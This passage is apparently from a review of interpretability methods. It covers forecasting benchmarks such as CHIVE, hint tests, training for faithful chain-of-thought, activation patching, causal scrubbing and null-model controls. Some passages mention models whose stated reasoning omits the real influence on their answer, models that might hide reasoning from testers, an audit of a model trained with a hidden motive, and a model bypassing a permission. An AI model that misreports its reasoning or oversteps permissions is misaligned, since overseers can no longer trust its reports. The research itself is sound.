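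Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured effects of the edits, not the investigator's explanations, because many of those explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. From each investigation, they take up to four claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". They count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15, and they discard anything in between. Renaming the parameters changed the rate from 87 to 3 percent, so the claim about that edit is true. Adding a comment explaining the parameters lowered the rate only to 73 percent, a change of 14 points, so a claim about that edit would be false. The false claims are plausible because the investigator thought each edit was worth trying.

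The researchers also removed claims whose causes were vague, whose edits changed several things at once, or whose effects did not recur when a model repeated the edit from its description. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma. The main results were the same without these filters.

### Three tools that did not help

CHIVE can test whether a tool for reading activations helps explain ordinary behaviour. A predictor received a conversation and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions, it could also use one of three tools up to five times. An activation oracle answered questions about the activations, a natural-language autoencoder described them in prose, and a sparse autoencoder listed the active features with their labels.

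The table shows how well three predictors did on the claims about Gemma. Each score is the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
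| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool led to better forecasts than reading the conversation alone, and two made Gemini's forecasts clearly worse. The tools did not help with a second target model, Qwen3-8B, either. Karvonen and colleagues varied how often the predictor could use each tool and had another model search overnight for better instructions and settings, but still found no benefit.

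The main reason seems to be that the tools rarely connected a cause with its effect. Their output usually mentioned the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit would change, but both were already visible in the conversation. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only three of 479 true claims. They contained weaker clues for 47 percent of the true claims, but also for 30 percent of the false ones. Adding these clues to forecasts based on the conversation changed the score by 0.001.

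The tools did affect the predictor's answers. With the natural-language autoencoder, Claude was more likely to answer that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74 to 81 percent on false claims but fell from 73 to 63 percent on true ones.

Descriptions can help or mislead the predictor. In one case, Gemma had wrongly explained an odd expression in some computer code as a way to "prevent compiler optimizations". The descriptions repeated this idea throughout and never mentioned the code's unusual origin, so the predictor correctly concluded that Gemma had memorized the association and would make the same mistake if it saw the expression alone. In another case, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The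 descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that the default setting did not matter.

These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's audit, in which natural-language autoencoders helped to uncover a hidden motive. But Anthropic had trained the audited model to have that motive, and Karvonen and colleagues point out that after such training, the activations often show signs of something that isn't in the prompt, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. When an ordinary phrase in the prompt causes the behaviour, nothing stands out.

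Supporters of these tools might reply that the tools are meant to suggest explanations, not to choose between them. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether models could suggest the same explanations without the tools. They used four cases in which natural-language autoencoders had suggested a cause, including the model that sometimes answered English questions in Russian. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models, whose training data predated the published cases, and asked each for its five best guesses. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60 percent of the time. These causes could therefore have been suggested without the tool, although four cases are a small sample.

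The negative result doesn't cover interventions or methods that trace circuits, because the predictor could only read activations. Letting it change them would have come close to running the experiment it was supposed to forecast. Nobody knows the best possible score, since some effects may be impossible to predict without trying the edit. The test is also only a stand-in for real use, because anyone who can edit the prompt can find the answer without a tool.

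Anthropic uses such tools in its system cards, the reports that accompany its new models, for cases where nobody knows the right answer. In a summary of their work, Karvonen and colleagues note that the behaviour in these reports is often more sophisticated than a coding mistake and may be represented more clearly inside the model. The claims are also often about what a model believed, for example that it thought bypassing a permission was legitimate. That claim is reassuring only if the model would have behaved differently had it thought otherwise, which is also a causal claim. The researchers conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only suggestive for now, and recommend that such reports separate what the tool revealed from what a reader could have learned from the conversation.

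### Predictors that bypass the explanation

A model used as a predictor may forecast well by doing the task itself. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* shows this with target models that classify short texts, for example by the profession of the person described. In one condition, the predictors received only a description of the task and the names of the categories, with no explanations or examples of the target model's decisions. They still forecast more than 70 percent of its decisions correctly on several datasets.

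The researchers chose texts so that the target model was wrong on half of them. A predictor that always gave the correct category would score 50 percent. To score 70 out of 100, a predictor must match the target model on at least 20 of the 50 texts that the target model got wrong. The two models apparently make many of the same mistakes, so a predictor that has learned nothing about the target model can score well even on a test that includes many of the target model's errors.

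Explanations added little to this. One method described the category "dentist" with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth", while another gave "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence against it. On texts about dentists, physicians and surgeons, the predictor's average score was 71.2 percent with either method. Explanations helped most where the categories were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. Telling predictors to imitate the target model generally made their predictions worse.

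One remedy is to replace the category names with labels such as "Class_0", so that the predictor has to learn from the explanations what each label means, but this rewards explanations for revealing the names. An invented explanation that gave only the category's original name, such as "surgeon" for Class_0, scored higher than every real method, even though it contained nothing about how the target model made decisions. Removing the exact names from the explanations would not solve the problem, because a synonym can reveal a category just as well.

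The researchers recommend including an empty explanation like this as a control, using several predictors, and choosing tasks that the predictors cannot easily solve. They tested only small predictors, with up to 15 billion weights and no step-by-step reasoning, so larger ones might use explanations more. But larger predictors may also be better at solving the task themselves, in which case explanations would help them less.

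### How the altered inputs affect the result

Results also depend on which altered inputs the researchers choose. If an input differs too much from the original, the predictor needs information that a faithful explanation would not contain. In an example from Mayne and colleagues, a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea one. To predict the model's answer to whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the predictor would also need to know what weight the model would give for the bill. Mayne and colleagues therefore used similar cases from real datasets, which also avoids impossible combinations of symptoms.

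Hong and Roth compared seven ways of altering questions and found that the best test depended on the predictor. When they added relevant facts to a question, the stronger predictor was right 62.7 percent of the time without an explanation, and the weaker one 40.5 percent. The stronger predictor therefore had less to gain from the explanations, although both saw the same ones. Replacing a word with a related one usually produced the largest gains for the weaker predictor, while changing words such as "some" to "all" was among the best tests for the stronger one.

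Even the ranking of explanation types can change. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (June 2026) compares explanations of three small models that answered questions about short passages. The predictor, GPT-5 mini, forecast each model's answer to a different question about the same passage. The table gives the range across the three models.

| Explanation | Change in exactly correct forecasts, in percentage points |
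|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | +18.4 to +24.0 |
| The most influential sentence in the passage | +9.9 to +16.9 |
| A reason written after the answer | +2.8 to +4.5 |
| The same influential evidence, rewritten fluently by a model | +1.7 to +2.4 |
| The most influential word or short phrase | −1.1 to +0.6 |

More fluent wording did not make the evidence more useful, another sign that plausible explanations need not help with prediction. Step-by-step reasoning was far more useful than a reason written afterwards, whereas Hong and Roth found almost no difference between the two on general knowledge questions. The reasoning in the June study often contained facts about the passage that also applied to the second question. For example, one model's reasoning included the fact that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. This helped GPT-5 mini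 predict that the model would give no answer when asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine opened.

Much of this help was not specific to the model that wrote the reasoning. Reasoning written by Llama-3-8B raised correct forecasts of that model's answers by 24.0 points and of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points, about three quarters as much.

CHIVE's conversations provide a harder test than either short passages or patient records. Karvonen and colleagues asked two target models to explain their unexpected behaviour and gave the explanations to five predictors, but the predictions did not improve. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the earlier tasks were yes-or-no decisions about a few listed features, while CHIVE uses odd behaviour in open-ended conversations. A normalized gain of 30 percent on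 medical records is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot can explain its mistakes.

### Hint tests and training for better explanations

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers increasingly use other models to check this reasoning for signs of trouble. A hint test checks whether the reasoning mentions a known influence on the answer. The researcher adds a hint to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and compares the model's answers with and without it. If the hint changes the answer, faithful reasoning should mention the hint.

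Such tests cover only the influences that researchers think to plant, and Mayne and colleagues note that they become less informative as models learn to resist hints. CHIVE found similar omissions without planting anything. One prompt asked Qwen3-8B to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses and attributed the choice to the show's popularity in its reasoning. But the show was first on the list, and when the investigator moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

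*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) uses forecasts to train models to write more faithful reasoning. The target model answers a question with and without a hint. A predictor reads the reasoning for the version with the hint and forecasts the answer to the version without it. If the forecast is wrong, the target model rewrites its reasoning, up to ten times, until the predictor gets it right. Training then makes the successful reasoning more likely and the misleading reasoning less likely. This discourages the model from misreporting whether it followed a hint, without discouraging it from following hints.

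To score the results, they use the measure

G = √(share of influenced answers identified × share of uninfluenced answers identified)

A predictor that correctly labels 90 percent of the influenced answers and 40 percent of the others scores √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. One that labels every answer "influenced" scores √(1 × 0) = 0, so a model cannot do well by mentioning the hint every time.

Training raised this score by about 35 points. Hase and Potts also trained models on questions that had no hints but were altered in other ways, for example to ask about the least likely outcome instead of the most likely. They kept only questions on which the predictor and the target model disagreed about the correct answer, so that the predictor could not succeed just by solving them. Accuracy on these questions rose by only about two points. The two figures use different measures, but the contrast suggests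 that admitting the influence of a hint is much easier to learn than giving reasons that apply to related questions. The improvement with hints was also narrow, since models trained on hints in favour of an answer did not become more faithful about hints against one.

Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on CHIVE's more varied examples to predict, after each conversation, whether a particular edit to the prompt would have changed their own behaviour. Both became much better at this, including on hint tests not used in training. On new CHIVE claims, they did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which only read the conversations. When the researchers trained models to write full explanations instead, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the confident claims in them were often wrong.

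The better forecasts do not seem to come from introspection. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on examples of their own behaviour and, separately, on examples of each other's. Each model forecast the other's behaviour as well as the other forecast its own. The earlier *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* found that self-knowledge gave the same two models an advantage in hint tests, and Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ. The varied examples may require more training before any advantage appears.

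The models that Mayne and colleagues tested had no clear incentive to misreport their reasoning, and the researchers leave open how far their results apply to a model that tries to hide it. A tester who suspects a model of hiding its reasoning cannot rely on its explanation, and has to examine what the model did, or change the input and see whether its answer changes.

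## Testing explanations by changing the model's internal states

Two networks can add the same three numbers in different orders. One adds the first two and then the third, while the other starts with the last two. Their outputs agree for every input, so predicting every output correctly does not show which method a network uses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this problem underspecification. An intervention can distinguish the networks because they compute different intermediate results. A researcher can change the sum of the first two numbers inside the first network and see the output change to match, but the second network contains no such sum.

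Researchers mainly use two kinds of intervention, ablation and activation patching. Ablation removes the information in one part of a network by setting that part's activation to zero, or by replacing it with its average over many inputs or its value on a randomly chosen input (resampling). If the network then performs worse, it presumably relied on that information. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of storing a part's activation while the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", then inserting it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the part probably matters for recalling where a landmark is.

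### Swapping a state between two inputs

An interchange intervention is a patch whose result the researcher forecasts from a hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis is that a network computes S, the sum of the first two numbers, and then adds the third, and that a group of neurons called L holds S. The test has four steps:

1. Run the network on (1, 2, 3). S should be 3, and the output is 6.
2. Run it on (4, 5, 6). S should be 9, and the output is 15. Store the activation of L.
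3. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but replace the activation of L with the stored one.
4. Compare the output with the one that the hypothesis implies, which is 9 + 3 = 12.

An output of 12 supports the hypothesis, but it doesn't rule out that L holds the sum of the last two numbers, because the swap would then give 1 + 11, which is also 12. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* works through the same hypothesis with (1, 3, 5) in place of (1, 2, 3), for which the two possibilities give different outputs.

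| What L holds | Output for (1, 2, 3) after the swap | Output for (1, 3, 5) after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 | 9 |
| The first number | 9 | 12 |
| The sum of the first two | 12 | 14 |
| The sum of the last two | 12 | 12 |
| The sum of all three | 15 | 15 |

Researchers therefore use many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's output after the corresponding swap. If the outputs match for 180 of 200 swaps, the accuracy is 90 percent. Stanford AI Lab points out that a network can answer every question correctly when nothing is swapped and still score below 100 percent, because it solves the task differently from the algorithm.

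If the outputs match after every swap, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that its steps have the same effects as the corresponding parts of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) develops a general theory of this relation that covers ablation, patching and even methods such as LIME that use only inputs and outputs. When the score is lower, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls the algorithm an approximate abstraction, with the score indicating how close the approximation is.

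According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), agreement under interventions does not establish where S is in the network. To claim that L holds S, a researcher also needs a mapping that assigns each variable in the algorithm its own part of the network.

In a large network, nobody knows in advance which neurons to swap, and the information may be spread over many of them. Distributed alignment search learns a rotation of the activations such that swapping one or a few of the rotated coordinates produces the outputs the algorithm implies. Because the rotation is trained to produce those outputs, the swap may produce them through a mechanism that the network never uses by itself.

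### Replacing everything that should not matter

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* tests a hypothesis about a whole network at once. It replaces every activation that, according to the hypothesis, is replaceable without harm, and then measures how much of the network's performance survives. In one example, a network receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B checks the second, and part D checks whether either test succeeded. The third number and part C should be irrelevant. For the input (5, 6, 7), this permits two kinds of replacement:

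- **Equivalent activations.** The activation of A can come from the input (8, 0, 4), because the first number is greater than 3 there too.
- **Irrelevant activations.** The activation of C can come from any input, and so can the second and third numbers that reach A.

The procedure works back from the output and makes all these replacements together, choosing the substitutes at random. Using random activations throughout the model would lower its performance, and researchers often report the share of that loss that scrubbing avoids. Suppose the average error is 2.0 normally, 4.0 with random activations and 3.3 after scrubbing. The hypothesis then accounts for (4.0 − 3.3)/(4.0 − 2.0), or 35 percent, of the performance.

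The Redwood researchers applied the method to a small language model's ability to continue repeated text, for example by predicting "B" after "A" if "AB" occurred earlier. *Causal Scrubbing, 2022*, a reader's notes on the work, reports that their initial hypothesis explained 35 percent of the model's performance and their revised hypothesis explained 86 percent. Among other changes, the revised hypothesis allowed the model to compare three consecutive tokens instead of one.

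A hypothesis can pass this test without being informative or correct. If it implies that every activation matters, none can be replaced, so the model's performance stays the same. The test also checks only whether inputs that are equivalent under the hypothesis are interchangeable, so the result would be the same if part A signalled "3 or less" instead of "greater than 3". Redwood Research acknowledges that the method cannot rule out every incorrect hypothesis.

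Averaging can also hide changes in a model's behaviour. If the model's error is 1 on each of two inputs, and scrubbing changes the errors to 0 and 2, the average is still 1 even though the model behaves differently on both inputs. Comparing the outputs for each input would reveal the change.

### How well a circuit accounts for a behaviour

Researchers who propose a circuit usually report a faithfulness score, which measures how much of the behaviour the circuit can produce without the rest of the network. A common form is

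faithfulness = (M_circuit − M_corrupted) / (M_clean − M_corrupted)

Here M measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer to a wrong one. M_clean is its value in a normal run, and M_corrupted is its value when the activations come from inputs that lack the relevant information. M_circuit is its value when only the circuit has its normal activations.

In a standard test, the model should complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" with "Mary". The language model GPT-2 Small gives the right name a logit 3.5 higher than the wrong one on average, which makes the right name about 33 times as probable. Suppose corruption lowers this logit difference to 0.5, and restoring the circuit raises it to 2.9. The circuit's faithfulness is then (2.9 − 0.5)/(3.5 − 0.5) = 0.8.

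A "circuit" consisting of the entire network would score 1, so this score should be used alongside other tests. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* tests whether six published circuits preserve the behaviour, how far the behaviour is confined to them, and whether they have unnecessary parts.

The same circuit can also get different scores depending on how the researcher ablates the rest of the model. In an invented example, the preference on one input is 3.5. The circuit contributes 1.5 of this, though its average contribution over all inputs is 0, and another part contributes 2 whatever the input. Setting the other part's contribution to zero leaves a preference of 1.5, while replacing it with its average leaves the full 3.5.

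| Ablation | M_circuit | M_corrupted | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set activations to zero | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5/3.5 = 0.43 |
| Set activations to their average | 3.5 | 2 | 1.5/1.5 = 1 |

The low score reflects the loss of a constant that the network relies on, and the high score reflects that only the circuit distinguishes between inputs. Redwood Research argues that researchers are usually interested in the second, whether a part carries information about the particular input, rather than whether the network would work without it. Redwood prefers resampling for this because averages can also disturb a network. If a part's activation is always 1 or −1, equally often, and later layers use only its absolute value, the average is 0, a value that never occurs. Inserting 0 changes the output, while inserting a random choice of 1 or −1 does not.

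Resampling still requires choosing which inputs the activations come from. If the random activations all come from sentences in which Mary's name comes first, they preserve information about the order of the names. Mechanistic Validity's *A01 — Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)*, part of the documentation for a set of tests, warns that patching scores depend on both the ablation method and the prompts. Faithfulness scores are therefore comparable only if they were measured with the same ablation method and the same prompts.

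### When other parts compensate

Ablation can miss an important part of a model when another part compensates for its removal. Suppose part P normally contributes 3 to the output, and a backup part Q makes up any shortfall, so Q normally contributes 0. If a researcher ablates P, Q contributes 3 and the output stays the same, so P appears irrelevant even though it normally supplies the full 3. Ablating Q alone also leaves the output unchanged. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites research that named this the "hydra effect".

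Ablating P and Q together would show that they matter, but a network with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs to test, and a part may have several backups. A researcher who suspects that Q is P's backup can instead hold Q at its normal value of 0 while ablating P. The output then falls to 0, which shows what P contributes in an ordinary run.

Even when an intervention changes the output, the effect may be hard to interpret. Lee and colleagues note that intervening on a feature often changes several behaviours at once, and that the same intervention may work on one input but not on a similar one.

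### Activating a dormant pathway

A patch can also produce the expected output through a pathway that the network does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies its input. From an input x, it computes three numbers, (x, 0, x), multiplies them by 0, 2 and 1 respectively, and adds the results to get x. The first number varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0, so the output depends on the input only through the third.

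Now suppose a researcher patches from the input 5 into the input 1, but only along the direction that combines the first two numbers equally. The internal states for these inputs are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1). The first numbers differ by 4, and the patch adds half of that difference to each of the first two numbers. The state becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network behaves as if its input were 5, although the third number, which normally carries the input, hasn't changed.

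Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names. If the patch carries the order, the model should choose the wrong name. They used distributed alignment search to learn one direction in a block of neurons in layer 8, which seems to contribute little to the task. The model reduces the block's 3,072 activations to 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the block's dimensions cannot affect the output. For comparison, they also learned a direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results. In the table, a fall of more than 100 percent means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

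| What they patched | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers that changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected component | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected component | 127.5% | 63.1% |

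Patching the whole block slightly helped the model choose the right name, but patching one direction within it made the model worse at this. Most of that direction's effect disappeared when the researchers removed the component that cannot influence the output. After the same removal in the residual stream, most of the effect remained, and other experiments supported the view that the direction there carries the order of the names.

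In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion". They show that the direction of the third number in the toy network fails the same check, even though that number obviously carries the signal. Part of this direction has no effect on the output, because a change in the third number can cancel a change in the second. Without that part, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. They also regard a success rate of 4.2 percent as a failure to find anything, since their own work routinely produces much higher rates. Makelov and colleagues had argued that one part of a model can matter without changing the answer by itself, because three parts with effects of this size would together change it.

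The reply shows that removing the disconnected component is not a reliable test on its own. It does not explain the contrast with the whole block, which is the more troubling result. If the block normally passes the order of the names to later layers, patching all of it should have some effect in the expected direction.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that if an activation is divided into parts at right angles to one another, the effects of patching the parts approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have more effect than the whole if the remaining parts together have the opposite effect. In the toy network, the sum is exact. Patching from 5 into 1 along the combined direction adds 4 to the output. Patching along the direction in which the first number rises as the second falls subtracts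 4, and patching the third number adds 4. These effects add up to 4, which is also the effect of patching the whole activation.

Distributed alignment search usually trains with an objective that keeps rewarding a larger effect, so it tends to select parts of the model's internal state whose effects other parts normally counteract. In the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, intervening on a learned direction just before the output moved the answer for film reviews three times as far as replacing the entire review did. Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, so that training aimed to match the effect of replacing the whole input. This removed most of the excess across 14 models.

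Given these results, a higher benchmark score is not by itself better evidence that a method has isolated a concept. CausalGym ranks methods by how strongly their interventions change a model's output, and distributed alignment search typically scores two to three times as high on it as patching the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute this lead to an excess effect, and they recommend comparing every learned effect with the effect of patching the whole activation at the same place. A learned direction with an excess effect may still carry the concept.

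### Fitting any network to any algorithm

Rotations are only one way to map activations to the steps of an algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if researchers allow any reversible map, they can fit any network to any algorithm for the task. Unlike Putnam's argument about the rock, this result holds even for swaps between inputs. It rests on five assumptions:

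- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer, so no information about the input is lost.
- At every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, because every input has its own activation, the map can in effect identify the inputs, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and choose an activation that makes the network output that answer. A perfect score therefore shows what the map can do, not how the network normally computes.

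The assumptions are fairly mild, and the experiments suggest that the last one is not needed in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested maps between Pythia language models and an algorithm that does the two-name task by checking the order of the names and then picking one. Maps built from small neural networks reached 100 percent interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The largest model they tested, with 410 million weights, began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map scored nearly 100 percent both before and after that point.

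The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. The score was low when the test sentences contained names that were absent from training, so testing on new kinds of input can expose some of these maps. This is not a complete defence, because the maps did work on new sentences with familiar names.

### What could justify a restriction

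The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. With linear maps, the 410-million-weight model came close to a perfect score only at the end of training, and its score roughly followed its ability to do the task. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to think that networks represent features linearly, but that they cannot formally justify this intuition. The restriction risks circularity, because researchers use these tests to learn how networks represent information, and allowing only linear maps assumes part of the answer. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that they too can learn the task themselves.

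Some independent evidence supports the restriction. As of August 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no large pretrained language model that represents a variable non-linearly and uses it in that form. However, researchers have mostly searched with linear tools, which would tend to miss such cases. Others have found clearly non-linear representations in small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols.

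Linear maps can also fit algorithms that a network does not follow. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman but connects to nothing later in the model, so the model's behaviour stays the same. A linear map can then combine this neuron with the direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Swapping the combined state between "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" changes the verb from "is" to "are", as if the model made verbs agree with gender.

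Real models already contain directions that separate sentences by gender, so they don't need the extra neuron. The researchers trained a map that produced this effect in Pythia-1B. They also proved that such a map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output. A similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

Carrying the one is a plausible hypothesis for how a language model adds, and the 2025 Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark includes it as a candidate algorithm. If a model follows it, swapping the carry from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Llama-3.1-8B solves more than 99 percent of such sums, but no rotation of the model's internal states tested in the benchmark could locate the carry. Sutter and colleagues then used slightly more flexible maps, allowing any reversible linear map of two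 of the rotated coordinates, and the swaps began to work.

They then removed those two coordinates from the model. Its accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, so it hardly needed them to add. Other parts of the model could have compensated for the removal, as the researchers acknowledge, but the geometry also suggests that the coordinates artificially combined two directions. The direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. In a genuine case, such as making a verb agree with a singular or plural subject, the two directions could be aligned.

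Restricting the maps to linear ones therefore needs further justification, since a small change in which maps are permitted can decide whether a test succeeds. Researchers can check a proposed class of maps by trying it on an algorithm that the network certainly does not follow, such as agreement between verbs and gender. If the maps fit that algorithm too, their success with carrying is weak evidence that the network carries.

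## Null models and rival explanations that fit equally well

Researchers can check a method by also running it on a null model, a system that certainly lacks what the method should find, and comparing the results. One example is testing the method on an algorithm that the network certainly does not follow. If the null model also scores 90 percent, then a score of 90 percent on the original test is weak evidence that the method found what it should.

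### A dead salmon and a random network

In 2009, the neuroscientist Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found that activity in parts of the salmon's brain predicted the emotional situations. The analysis had tested many small regions separately without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual threshold, a test gives a positive result 5 percent of the time even when there is no real effect, so 1,000 such tests produce about 50 false positives. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with 1,000 tests, a result counts only if chance would produce it less than once in 20,000 times.

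*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025, since revised) gives a similar demonstration with BERT. The researchers gave the network random weights, so it had learned nothing, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. They averaged each sentence's activations at each layer and found the main directions in which the averages varied. Some of these directions correlated with whether the review was positive. A simple probe (a small model trained on the activations) also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

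Correcting for the number of tests removes the correlations, but it does not deal with every result of this kind. Random weights scramble the words of a sentence without erasing them, and a word such as "awful" is good evidence of the reviewer's opinion. A probe can therefore do much better than guessing on a network that has learned nothing, so the trained network needs a comparison with random networks. In a larger experiment, the researchers trained probes on 1,000 sentences, using the ordinary BERT and 100 versions with random weights. For each layer they calculated

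p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

If 4 of the 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 5/101, or about 0.05. Every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but none differed significantly from the random networks. The later layers came closer to a significant difference. When the probes identified parts of speech instead, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks.

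The same comparison can also support a claim. Probes on the small language model Pythia-160M estimated the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The model's embeddings, the numbers that represent each token before the first layer, accounted for about 45 percent of the variation in location. Passing the embeddings through layers with random weights lowered this to 38 percent. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and the difference was clear by the final layer. This suggests that the trained layers had learned something about geography beyond what the embeddings contained.

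Twenty random networks are enough for a single test at the 0.05 level, since the smallest possible p is then 1/21, or 0.048. But testing 12 layers with a Bonferroni correction requires a p of no more than 0.05/12, or 1/240, and therefore at least 239 random networks.

### Heatmaps that ignore the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied this kind of control to image heatmaps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They argued that a heatmap can help someone debug a model only if it depends on the weights, which contain what the model has learned. For the model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, for example, the gradient gives the two inputs the scores w₁ and w₂, so changing the weights changes the explanation. They replaced the weights of image classifiers with random numbers, all at once, one layer after another, or in a single layer, and compared the heatmaps before and after. A second test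 compared heatmaps from a normally trained model with those from a model trained on shuffled labels.

The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM do not depend on the model's weights or training data. They resemble edge detectors, which outline the objects in a picture without using the model. Integrated Gradients did better in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021). Randomizing the last layer's weights reduced the correlation between the old and new pixel rankings to close to zero.

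However, whether a heatmap method passes the sanity check depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests with images that contain two objects, such as a digit and a shape. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation passed because it highlighted the right object for each network and its heatmaps looked different for a random network. In a photograph of a single object, an edge detector and a faithful heatmap may both highlight that object, which makes them hard to tell apart.

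Passing the test is also weaker evidence than some researchers assume. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that randomizing a new classifier's weights greatly changed its heatmaps, and concludes that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". But a program that used the weights only as a seed for highlighting random pixels would also pass. The test can detect heatmaps that don't depend on the model, but passing it doesn't show that a heatmap is faithful.

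### Control tasks for probes

Random weights help to show where information comes from, but a probe may also succeed because it has learned the task itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this by giving probes a task with no linguistic content. The task assigns each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random, and the word keeps that tag in every sentence, so "run" might always count as an adverb. A probe can succeed at this only by memorizing each word's tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

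The table shows the results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger neural network scored only 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real tags, and its capacity to memorize could explain that gain.

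Selectivity can also differ when accuracy is nearly the same. A linear probe was 96.6 percent accurate on ELMo's second layer and 96.3 percent accurate on an untrained network, but its selectivity was 31.4 on the second layer and 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe relied less on recognising individual words when it used the trained layer.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption behind this measure. One of its probes scored 74 percent on random tags, which made it appear the least selective, although the paper's other results suggested the opposite. The researchers point out that activations which identify each word already contain much of what the control task requires, so a high score need not come from the probe alone. This is a fair objection to ranking probes by selectivity. But a probe that can look up a random tag for each word can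 also look up the word's most common real tag, so low selectivity is still a reason to doubt what the score on real tags shows.

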